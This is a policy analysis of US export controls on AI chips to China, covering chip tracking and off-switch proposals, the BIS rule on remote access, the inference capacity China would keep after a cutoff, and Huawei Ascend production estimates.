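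Withdrawing these export licences would stop only the undelivered chips, which far outnumber those that have arrived. But the undelivered chips may not arrive even if the licences stay in place. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. It still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres near zero as of August, so much of the $2.4 billion may have come from other products.

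### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Congress is close to requiring a security mechanism for exported AI chips, but its purpose is to find out where a chip has gone. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

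The bill's definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the department could choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, attestations by companies and location signals from the chip as ways to comply. An inspection every few months would satisfy the bill without any change to the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

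The quoted definition does not require a chip to stop working after diversion. But the bill would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study is the most likely way for the bill to lead to a disabling requirement.

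As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law, and Congress had not released or passed the final version of the annual defence bill that was due to include it. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion on 3 December, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the text had changed very little. If it becomes law in December, the one-year deadline would fall in December 2027. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China for at least 18 months.

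The chip industry disputed for some time whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

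On 30 November, Nvidia said in a statement that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, specialised firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the American export-control agency.

Nvidia Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's server to read data about the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the program as open source and read-only. The program supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips, unlike the later two generations, cannot prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

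According to TRT World, an early version estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer is weaker evidence, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations in the audits or when the requirement will start.

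Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour, and that Nvidia designed it this way to avoid suspicions about back doors. Jacobs also expected it to do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. The new requirement partly addresses this problem for foreign neoclouds, but a smuggler's customer in China will not install the program.

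Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even at 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 chips would total 250,000 H100e, less than 1% of the roughly 32 million worldwide by mid-2026. If Nvidia expands the coverage, it will affect smuggling mainly by exposing the intermediaries, whom Nvidia can then refuse to supply.

### A buyer can refuse a chip with an off-switch

If Congress required an off-switch in every new chip sold to China, the United States could cut off only the chips that Chinese firms bought afterwards. If those firms had received all 880,000 approved chips, each with an off-switch, the United States could have cut off about a third of the computing power inside China, counting each chip as one H100e. With only the 40,000 that seem to have arrived, it could have cut off about 2%.

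Beijing has shown that it is willing to restrict purchases. In August 2025, after the dispute over back doors, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In January 2026, as Washington moved to allow H200 sales to China, press reports described Chinese customs officials telling agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials telling technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing later allowed some purchases with conditions. Neither chip had a known off-switch, so a chip with an openly advertised one would presumably meet more resistance.

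Fear of a cutoff may not have been Beijing's main motive for blocking purchases of Nvidia chips, since fewer Nvidia chips in China also means more customers for Huawei. The motive matters for predicting what Beijing would do if Chinese chipmakers could not fill the orders. Chinese firms clearly want Nvidia's chips, and the sellers asked Washington for permission to export 3.4 million of them. Blocking the purchases disappoints these firms, and Beijing may relent if they fall too far behind.

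A state that refuses revocable chips also gives up computing power. If a supplier disables a chip after two years of a four-year useful life, the buyer has still had half of its use, while a buyer who refused it got none. On this measure alone, a state should accept revocable chips whenever it has no equally good substitute to spend the money on, and keep work that must not stop on other hardware. The argument for refusing is that companies that build their software around Nvidia's chips become harder to move to domestic ones, and that the supplier can use the threat of a shutdown to extract concessions even if it never carries it out. A sudden loss during a crisis is also worse than a gradual shortage that planners have prepared for.

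If the United States required an off-switch in every exported chip, Beijing couldn't keep the switches out just by blocking official purchases, because smugglers buy chips that Nvidia sells to Malaysia or the Gulf. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025. Two years at that rate would add 960,000 H100e, all of which Washington could switch off if the chips were newly made and the switches still worked. The total would fall as smugglers' customers learned to ask for older chips or a lower price. The requirement would do more harm to the supplier, because buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia would have to accept that Washington could switch off their data centres too. Some might buy from another company instead, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose a switch as well as the security reason that Reber gave.

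A state that holds a disabled chip may also try to restore it, and nobody has yet proved how well a mechanism would resist.

### Rented chips need no off-switch

These difficulties do not apply to chips in someone else's data centre, where the operator can close the customer's account. The United States can use its laws to press even a foreign operator to do this, because most operators want to keep buying American chips.

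Until recently the law seemed to allow such rentals, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule applies while the agency collects comments, so BIS may still revise it.

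Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, regulators multiply its peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, that gives

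1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by current standards, but it could repeat the 2.788-million-GPU-hour training run behind DeepSeek's V3 in about five months if it were as efficient as the original cluster. Chinese firms still could not keep most of their rented capacity by staying below the threshold. They would have to split the million rented H100e across about 1,350 data centres, which could not be linked because the limit applies to linked data centres as a whole.

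The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts using its chips for this purpose, even if no licence was necessary when they arrived. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator can't avoid the rule by selling through an intermediary, and if it won't say who its customers are, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign.

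The penalty threatens an operator's future chip supply, so an operator that expects to buy Vera Rubin chips next year has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers, while one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will also consider measures such as import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That would make large rentals by Chinese customers harder to hide.

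Some rented capacity will probably continue, because the Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case and may license some of the existing services. It could still cut off that capacity later by refusing to renew the licences. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show a customer. On Corvino's figures, all of China's recommendation systems need only about 55,000 installed H100e (30,000 ÷ 0.55), or 5% of the rented capacity even if they all ran abroad. The rule covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that never left the United States. Washington would need another power to make an American cloud company close a Chinese customer's account on those chips.

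A second part of the rule restricts the growth of this capacity. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. Under the exemption for American buyers, Oracle could still bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it would need the other licence if it planned to rent them to ByteDance above the threshold.

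It is unclear whether the rule would survive a court challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this authority. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. Congress may settle the matter, since Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions on remote access. Even if a court narrowed the new rules, suppliers such as NVIDIA, which says it is applying them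 worldwide, could make compliance a condition of sale.

If every operator closed its Chinese accounts in February 2027, China would lose about a million H100e and keep roughly 1.86 million at home. The United States would then have almost nothing left to cut off at short notice. China's loss could be smaller, because the 90-day period gives operators and customers time to move servers, and some of the chips could end up among those counted as smuggled. If Washington instead licensed the rentals for short periods, it would keep the power to end them, but Chinese developers could continue training models on the chips in the meantime.

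## What can a state still do with models it has already trained?

After a cutoff, a state still has the model weights stored on its own disks, and they take up little room. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which the company previewed in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up about 0.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

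The state need not have trained the model itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, documentation from the software vendor Alauda, lists a compressed copy at about 151 gigabytes, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. American firms publish open models too. However, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), by hardware testers at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in June that an earlier Kimi model still beat Nvidia's best open model on coding.

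The programs that serve these models to users, such as vLLM and SGLang, are open source, so a state can keep copies of them too. But it loses access to the closed foreign models that its firms use over the network, because the owners never hand over the weights.

### The smallest machine that can run a large model

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, whose parameters form many separate blocks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. According to NVIDIA, each token uses 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so the server has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory. The memory requirement therefore determines the smallest machine that can run the model, while arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth determine how many people the machine can serve.

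For V4-Pro, that machine can be a single server. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a post from an open-source AI research group, describes one with eight H20s of the 141-gigabyte version. It generated up to 271 tokens a second for one user. The best comparable figure for Nvidia's newer B300 was 384, even though the B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed in the number formats the two tests used. The gap is so small because generation speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the B300's is only 1.67 times higher.

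The single server has almost no memory to spare, though, so it can handle only one request at a time with a million-token prompt. LMSYS ran four at once by spreading the model over two servers.

Chinese hardware can do the same on a similar scale. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives instructions for running the smaller model on one Ascend server with eight cards, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a setup for running the larger one across four servers. Alauda tested V4-Flash on eight Ascend cards with only 32 gigabytes of memory each.

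### How many chips a public service needs

DeepSeek has disclosed enough about its own service to work this out. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the company's figures for the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. The service for its V3 and R1 models used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. It took in 608 billion tokens of prompts and wrote 168 billion tokens of output. For 342 billion of the prompt tokens, it could reuse results saved on disk from earlier processing.

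- 226.75 servers × 8 = 1,814 chips
- 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.94 million tokens a second
- 1.94 million ÷ 1,814 ≈ 1,070 tokens a second per chip

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second, presumably per user. If so, DeepSeek's service was writing about 93,000 answers at once, or 51 per chip. An H800 counts as one H100e, so the service used the equivalent of about 0.1% of the 1.86 million H100e that China would keep at home if it lost all its rented chips.

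DeepSeek reported these numbers itself, but an outside test makes them believable. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a run on 96 H100s in which each server reading prompts processed 52,300 tokens a second and each server writing answers produced 22,300. At those speeds, DeepSeek's load would need 59 servers for the prompt tokens that weren't cached on disk and 87 for the output, or 146 in total. DeepSeek used 227, so it got about 64% of the test speed. Some of the gap is spare capacity for busy hours and broken machines, and some may come from prompts longer than the test's 2,000 tokens. It seems reasonable to expect about 64% of test speed from other chips too.

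V4-Pro has about 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 and R1. On H20s, LMSYS measured 8,450 prompt tokens a second per server for reading and 4,670 tokens a second per server for writing. DeepSeek's load of February 2025 would then need:

- Writing: 1.94 million ÷ 4,670 ≈ 416 servers
- Reading: 266 billion uncached tokens ÷ 86,400 ÷ 8,450 ≈ 364 servers
- Together: 780 servers, or 6,240 chips at test speed
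- At 64% of test speed: about 9,700 chips

That is less than 1% of the 1.5 million H20s Chinese firms bought. It comes to about 1,450 H100e, fewer than DeepSeek used for the smaller models in 2025, partly because H100e understates the H20's performance at inference. LMSYS used the 141-gigabyte H20 for writing, and a state with only the 96-gigabyte version would have to spread the model across more chips.

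Software strongly affects how fast a state can run its trained models on the chips it still has. *Together with SGLang* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that each H20 server running R1 at the Chinese payments company Ant Group generated 5,700 tokens a second. A year later, the much larger V4-Pro ran only 18% slower on the same kind of chip because the software had improved and the model was designed to run more efficiently.

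| Chip | Model | Where the speed comes from | Chips for DeepSeek's February 2025 load |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | V3 and R1 | DeepSeek's actual service | 1,814 |
| H20 | V4-Pro | LMSYS test, at 64% | 9,700 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | V4-Pro | SemiAnalysis test, at 64% | up to 1,500 |
| Ascend | V4-Pro | Cunningham's estimate | 2,600 to 4,000 |

The GB200 row uses SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T*, which gives 9,584 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 42 tokens a second. The per-chip figure is assumed to count prompt tokens as well as output. If it counts output alone, the service would need far fewer chips.

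The Ascend row is the weakest. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) starts from a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could process 6.9 trillion V4-Pro tokens a day in theory and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion in practice, or 194 to 300 million per chip. DeepSeek's 2025 load was 776 billion tokens a day, including prompts. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware, adjusted for the gap between the model and measured systems.

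Huawei's own engineers reported a higher speed for an earlier generation. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives 2,400 tokens a second per Ascend 910C, with each user receiving 20 a second. That is close to the 2,790 that LMSYS got from an H100 used for writing. Shan and colleagues said in June that they had measurements of V4 on Huawei chips and planned to publish a like-for-like comparison with the H200 and B200.

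There is now little doubt that Huawei's Ascend chips can run trained models, because Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on Huawei chips since launch day. Running other models on them takes more effort. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study, describes the Ascend version of vLLM as a separate, fast-changing codebase that supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

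### Demand has grown since then

The load in February 2025 is a poor guide to what a state needs now. Cunningham infers from DeepSeek's estimated revenue and its prices that its paid services handled 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026, or 4 to 13 times the February 2025 total, not counting its free chatbot. The 16,000 Ascend chips he considers would cover the bottom of that range, but the top would take 33,000 to 52,000.

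Token totals can overstate the chips needed, because a token of stored history takes much less computation to process than a new one. On a test that imitates coding agents, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* reports up to 65,387 tokens a second per chip, nearly seven times the GB200 figure in the table. This is probably because an agent sends its whole history again at every step, and the server retrieves most of it from storage. When extra tokens come from agents, the number of chips needed therefore grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

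Long reasoning also requires many chips, in this case because the model must generate all of it as new output. Suppose a billion people each asked ten questions a day, and the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each question. That makes 50 trillion output tokens a day, or 579 million a second. At DeepSeek's rate of 1,070 output tokens a second per chip, the service would need about 540,000 H800s. If the same billion people sent only a few short queries and each used 1,000 tokens a day, as ChinaTalk assumes for casual users, it would need about 2,300.

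ChinaTalk estimates that AI token use worldwide is growing about fivefold a year. Demand for chips grows more slowly, because engineers keep getting more out of each one. LMSYS more than doubled V4-Pro's output per H20 through software changes, from 320 to 703 tokens a second in one test. Shan and colleagues found that a B200 system's output per megawatt rose by about 1.7 times in the six weeks after V4-Pro's release, on unchanged hardware. Corvino's demand estimate for China in spring 2026 implied an installed base of about 431,000 H100e for inference. On the pessimistic assumption that the chips needed also grow fivefold a year, demand would reach 1.86 million H100e in about 11 months, around spring 2027, and China would have no computing power left at home for training.

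There is direct evidence that at least one Chinese service was short of chips in 2026, even while Chinese firms still had their rented chips abroad. Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reports that DeepSeek, when it released V4, said the model would have throughput problems until Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems shipped in quantity in the second half of the year. One company's warning doesn't prove a national shortage, but it suggests that commercial services would have little spare capacity to absorb a cutoff.

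A government that had to ration could do several things:

- **Move users to smaller models.** By Cunningham's estimate the same 16,000 Ascend chips could process 3.5 times as many tokens with V4-Flash as with V4-Pro.
- **Borrow from training.** Corvino's training pool of 128,000 H100e would add 30% to the chips available for inference. DeepSeek already shifts servers between the two, giving them to research and training at night when fewer people use its chatbot.
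- **Slow the service down.** In the LMSYS tests, H20s wrote about 20% more in total when each user got 22 tokens a second instead of 36, although the two set-ups also differed in size and software.

### How many agents can the chips run?

An agent may work for hours, calling tools and reading their results. Running continuously at 30 tokens a second, it would write 2.6 million tokens a day, equal to the total that 2,600 of ChinaTalk's casual users read and write. DeepSeek's public service produced about as many tokens in February 2025 as 65,000 such agents would have.

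The best measurements come from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public code (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The sessions last up to 200 turns, and the context can grow past 100,000 tokens. The benchmark adds simulated agents until the system can no longer give them the required speed. For V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second per agent, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200.

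The GB300's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only a few times the H200's, so peak speed alone doesn't explain the 41-fold gap in agents. Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 chips closely enough to share one model efficiently, and Nvidia's engineers tuned it for the test. Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up itself and warns that a vendor might get considerably more from the chip.

The H20 tests suggest that 1.4 is too low. Each H20 used for writing handled 16 requests at once, at 36 tokens a second per user. If an agent writes about 300 tokens a turn at 30 a second, waits a second for its tool and then sends 1,000 new tokens, it needs about 91 tokens of reading a second. An H20 used for reading processes 1,056 a second, enough for about 12 agents. Each agent therefore takes 1/16 of a writing chip and 1/12 of a reading chip, which works out to about seven agents per H20. Longer contexts and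 traffic spikes would lower that, but even half of it is more than the benchmark found for the H200, a much faster chip.

The only estimate for Ascend chips is Cunningham's, that three to five of them match one B300, a close relative of the GB300. If that ratio holds for agent work, one Ascend could run 12 to 19 agents. The ratio may well not hold, because the GB300's advantage tends to be larger on agent work than on ordinary chat.

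| 10,000 of these chips | Agents on V4-Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 575,000 | Benchmark, tuned by Nvidia |
| Ascend | 115,000 to 190,000 | Cunningham's ratio |
| H20 | up to 70,000 | Calculation from LMSYS tests |
| H200 | 14,000 | Benchmark, not tuned by Nvidia |

China's 650,000 Ascend 910Cs could run about 7.5 million agents at the low end of Cunningham's ratio, or 0.9 million if each chip performs no better than an untuned H200. Either number is enough for a very large state programme but far too few to give every Chinese worker an agent that runs all day.

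### Which uses need the most computing power?

The table below compares the chips needed for some uses with the 1.86 million H100e that China would keep at home. The surveillance and business figures are Corvino's estimates of chips in constant use, divided by 0.55, his utilization rate for inference chips.

| Use | H100e needed | Share of the home stock |
|---|---|---|
| 800 analysts or researchers using V4-Flash at once | about 12 | under 0.001% |
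| 1,000 hacking agents running day and night on V4-Pro | 45 to 700 | under 0.04% |
| Short chatbot queries from a billion people | 2,300 | 0.1% |
| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | 82,000 | 4% |
| Business use | 91,000 | 5% |
| Ten long reasoned answers a day for a billion people | 540,000 | 29% |
| One hour of agent work a day for a billion people | 1.8 million or more | about 100% |

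The first row comes from SGLang's recommended set-up for V4-Flash on 16 Ascend cards. The target speed is 20 tokens a second per user, and the load test runs up to 800 requests in parallel. In the last row, a billion people each use an agent for one hour a day. If they spread their use evenly over the day, about 42 million agents run at once, which would take 725,000 GB300s. China has far fewer than that, and its older chips would do worse.

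A ministry could run intelligence analysis and research by a small group on a few servers, which a government that expected a cutoff could set aside in advance. Cyber operations would also need only a few servers, if a thousand agents is about the right scale. A state that attacked thousands of targets at once would need more, but even a hundred times as many agents would take at most 4% of the home stock.

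Military computing is the hardest item to estimate. Corvino says military AI leaves essentially no public trace, and his figure combines it with surveillance and industrial uses. Much of that total may be surveillance, since following people across 600 to 700 million cameras takes data-centre chips even if processors near the cameras do the first detection. The estimate also excludes training military models. But even if the true figure were five times his estimate, it would take 22% of the home stock, and the state could give it priority over shopping apps.

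Business use may need much less compute than the table shows, since Corvino assumed only 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 17.8 million in 2025, or 10 million excluding prompt tokens read from disk. Businesses using large closed models would get fewer tokens per chip than DeepSeek's customers, but probably not 12 times fewer.

Most of the state's own uses would therefore continue after a cutoff if the chips already in the country kept working. The cutoff would mainly constrain mass-market agents and long reasoning, which also bring in much of the money that Chinese AI companies spend on their next models.

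### How a frozen model ages

A model that a state stops improving keeps its absolute capability and becomes weaker only relative to newer models. If its knowledge is out of date, operators can put recent documents in the prompt.

Epoch AI measures the frontier with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, a frontier model frozen today would trail the best new model by about 24 points after about 20 months. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and its GPT-5, from August 2025. Most Chinese models start some way behind the frontier, so they would trail by more.

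The lag hurts most in contests such as cyber operations, because a rival can use its newer models to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks first. Extra chips help somewhat, since the state can run more agents or let each one reason for longer, but nobody has shown how many agents running older models it takes to match one running a newer model in this kind of contest.

The state can also keep improving its model through post-training. In this stage, which follows training on a huge body of text, the developer trains the model on examples and rewards good attempts at tasks. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so inference chips can do much of it. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new V4-Flash with the same size and design as the April version. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek says that extra post-training alone lifted the model well above the April preview of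 V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters. These are the company's own results, and the gains from repeatedly post-training one model probably shrink.

A state can also replace its old model by downloading a newer one, as long as others keep publishing open models. Chinese companies make most of the best ones, so a cutoff that slowed their training would also slow the supply of new models to every other state that relies on Chinese models.

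## How much can Huawei Ascend and other domestic accelerators replace?

If China lost the chips it rents abroad, it would have to replace them with accelerators of its own design, most of which are Huawei Ascends. Ascends fall further short of Nvidia's best chips in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth, so the number needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the job.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100e) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
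|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Tom's Hardware) covers the September 2026 roadmap and is the source of Huawei's memory figures. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its score is based on a comparison of 16-bit speeds.

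A 950DT has more than three times the arithmetic speed of an H20 and the same memory bandwidth, so it can replace an H20 for almost any task if the software works. Matching an H100's arithmetic speed takes two 950DTs, but one is enough to match its memory bandwidth. A B300 is as fast as five 950DTs in 8-bit arithmetic and has the memory bandwidth of two. In 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use for inference, a B300 is almost seven times as fast as a 950DT (13.5 PFLOPS against 2).

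Ascend chips perform worse relative to Nvidia's than their peak speeds suggest. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) converts this to about 593 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or 80% of the 910C's peak. That figure is 60% of the H100's peak of 989, but the paper also cites tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached about 435 TFLOPS, or 58% of its peak. At 0.6 of an H100 each, the 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counted would be worth 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

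### Two chips from one die

Huawei sells the same 950 compute die with two kinds of memory because the two stages of inference have different bottlenecks. Reading the prompt (prefill) depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while writing the answer (decode) depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Prefill needs less bandwidth because the chip can load a weight once and use it on many tokens of the prompt.

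DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, or about 24.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If one chip had to load all of them for every token, a 950PR could do so 65 times a second and a 950DT 163 times. Real servers divide the model among many chips and serve many users at once, but a 950DT still has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of a 950PR.

Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu gives two reasons for a separate prefill chip (Xu 2025). AI agents send ever longer prompts, which take more arithmetic to read, and cheaper memory in the chip that reads them can save customers money.

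Epoch AI says Huawei also used slower memory in the 950PR because it could not get enough HBM. When the chip went into mass production in early 2026, Chinese factories made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own low-cost HBM. But a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for ordinary HBM, and the 950PR has the same memory capacity as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI concludes that the memory is probably LPDDR or something close to it.

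The 950PR can do about 625 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, close to the H100 (590) and the B300 (about 620), which operators use for both prefill and decode. A state short of 950DTs could therefore run decode on 950PRs too, at roughly half an H100's speed.

### What Huawei can build in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. A Wall Street Journal report gave the same number for Huawei's expected shipments. Those chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

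The estimate works from memory supplies, because memory limits how many Ascends Huawei can finish:

| Chips made in 2026 | Units | H100e | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | 331,000 | Stockpile of Samsung HBM, stretched by smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
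| 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The H100e column is the number of units multiplied by the scores in the earlier table. It totals about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's figure. The 510,000 chips that use foreign memory provide 43% of the computing power. In a summary of a September 2026 press roundtable, Huawei (2026) quotes Xu as saying that although Chinese chips may be less advanced, "at least their supply is assured". Because of the foreign memory, that can be true of at most 57% of the computing power in the 2026 batches.

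The 2026 output looks better on memory bandwidth. The four batches have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second, equal to that of 1.15 million H100s and about two-thirds that of the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese firms bought from Nvidia.

Outside estimates of Huawei's production vary widely, so these totals are uncertain. For 2025, McGuire cites estimates of 200,000 AI chips from the US Commerce Department, 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is at least twice as high as any of these, though part of the difference may come from counting older 910Bs. Huawei's own announcements support the higher estimates. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), a keynote from September, says the company has deployed over 1,000 Atlas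 900 A3 systems, each of which links up to 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. A thousand full systems would contain 384,000 chips, and many other 910Cs probably went into smaller servers.

### The foreign parts inside

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, and that one chip in five fails during packaging, when the factory joins the processor to its memory. The calculation then runs as follows:

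- Huawei's part of the stockpile: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB
- Left for 2026: about 45 million GB, enough for 45 million ÷ 128 × 0.8 ≈ 280,000 910Cs

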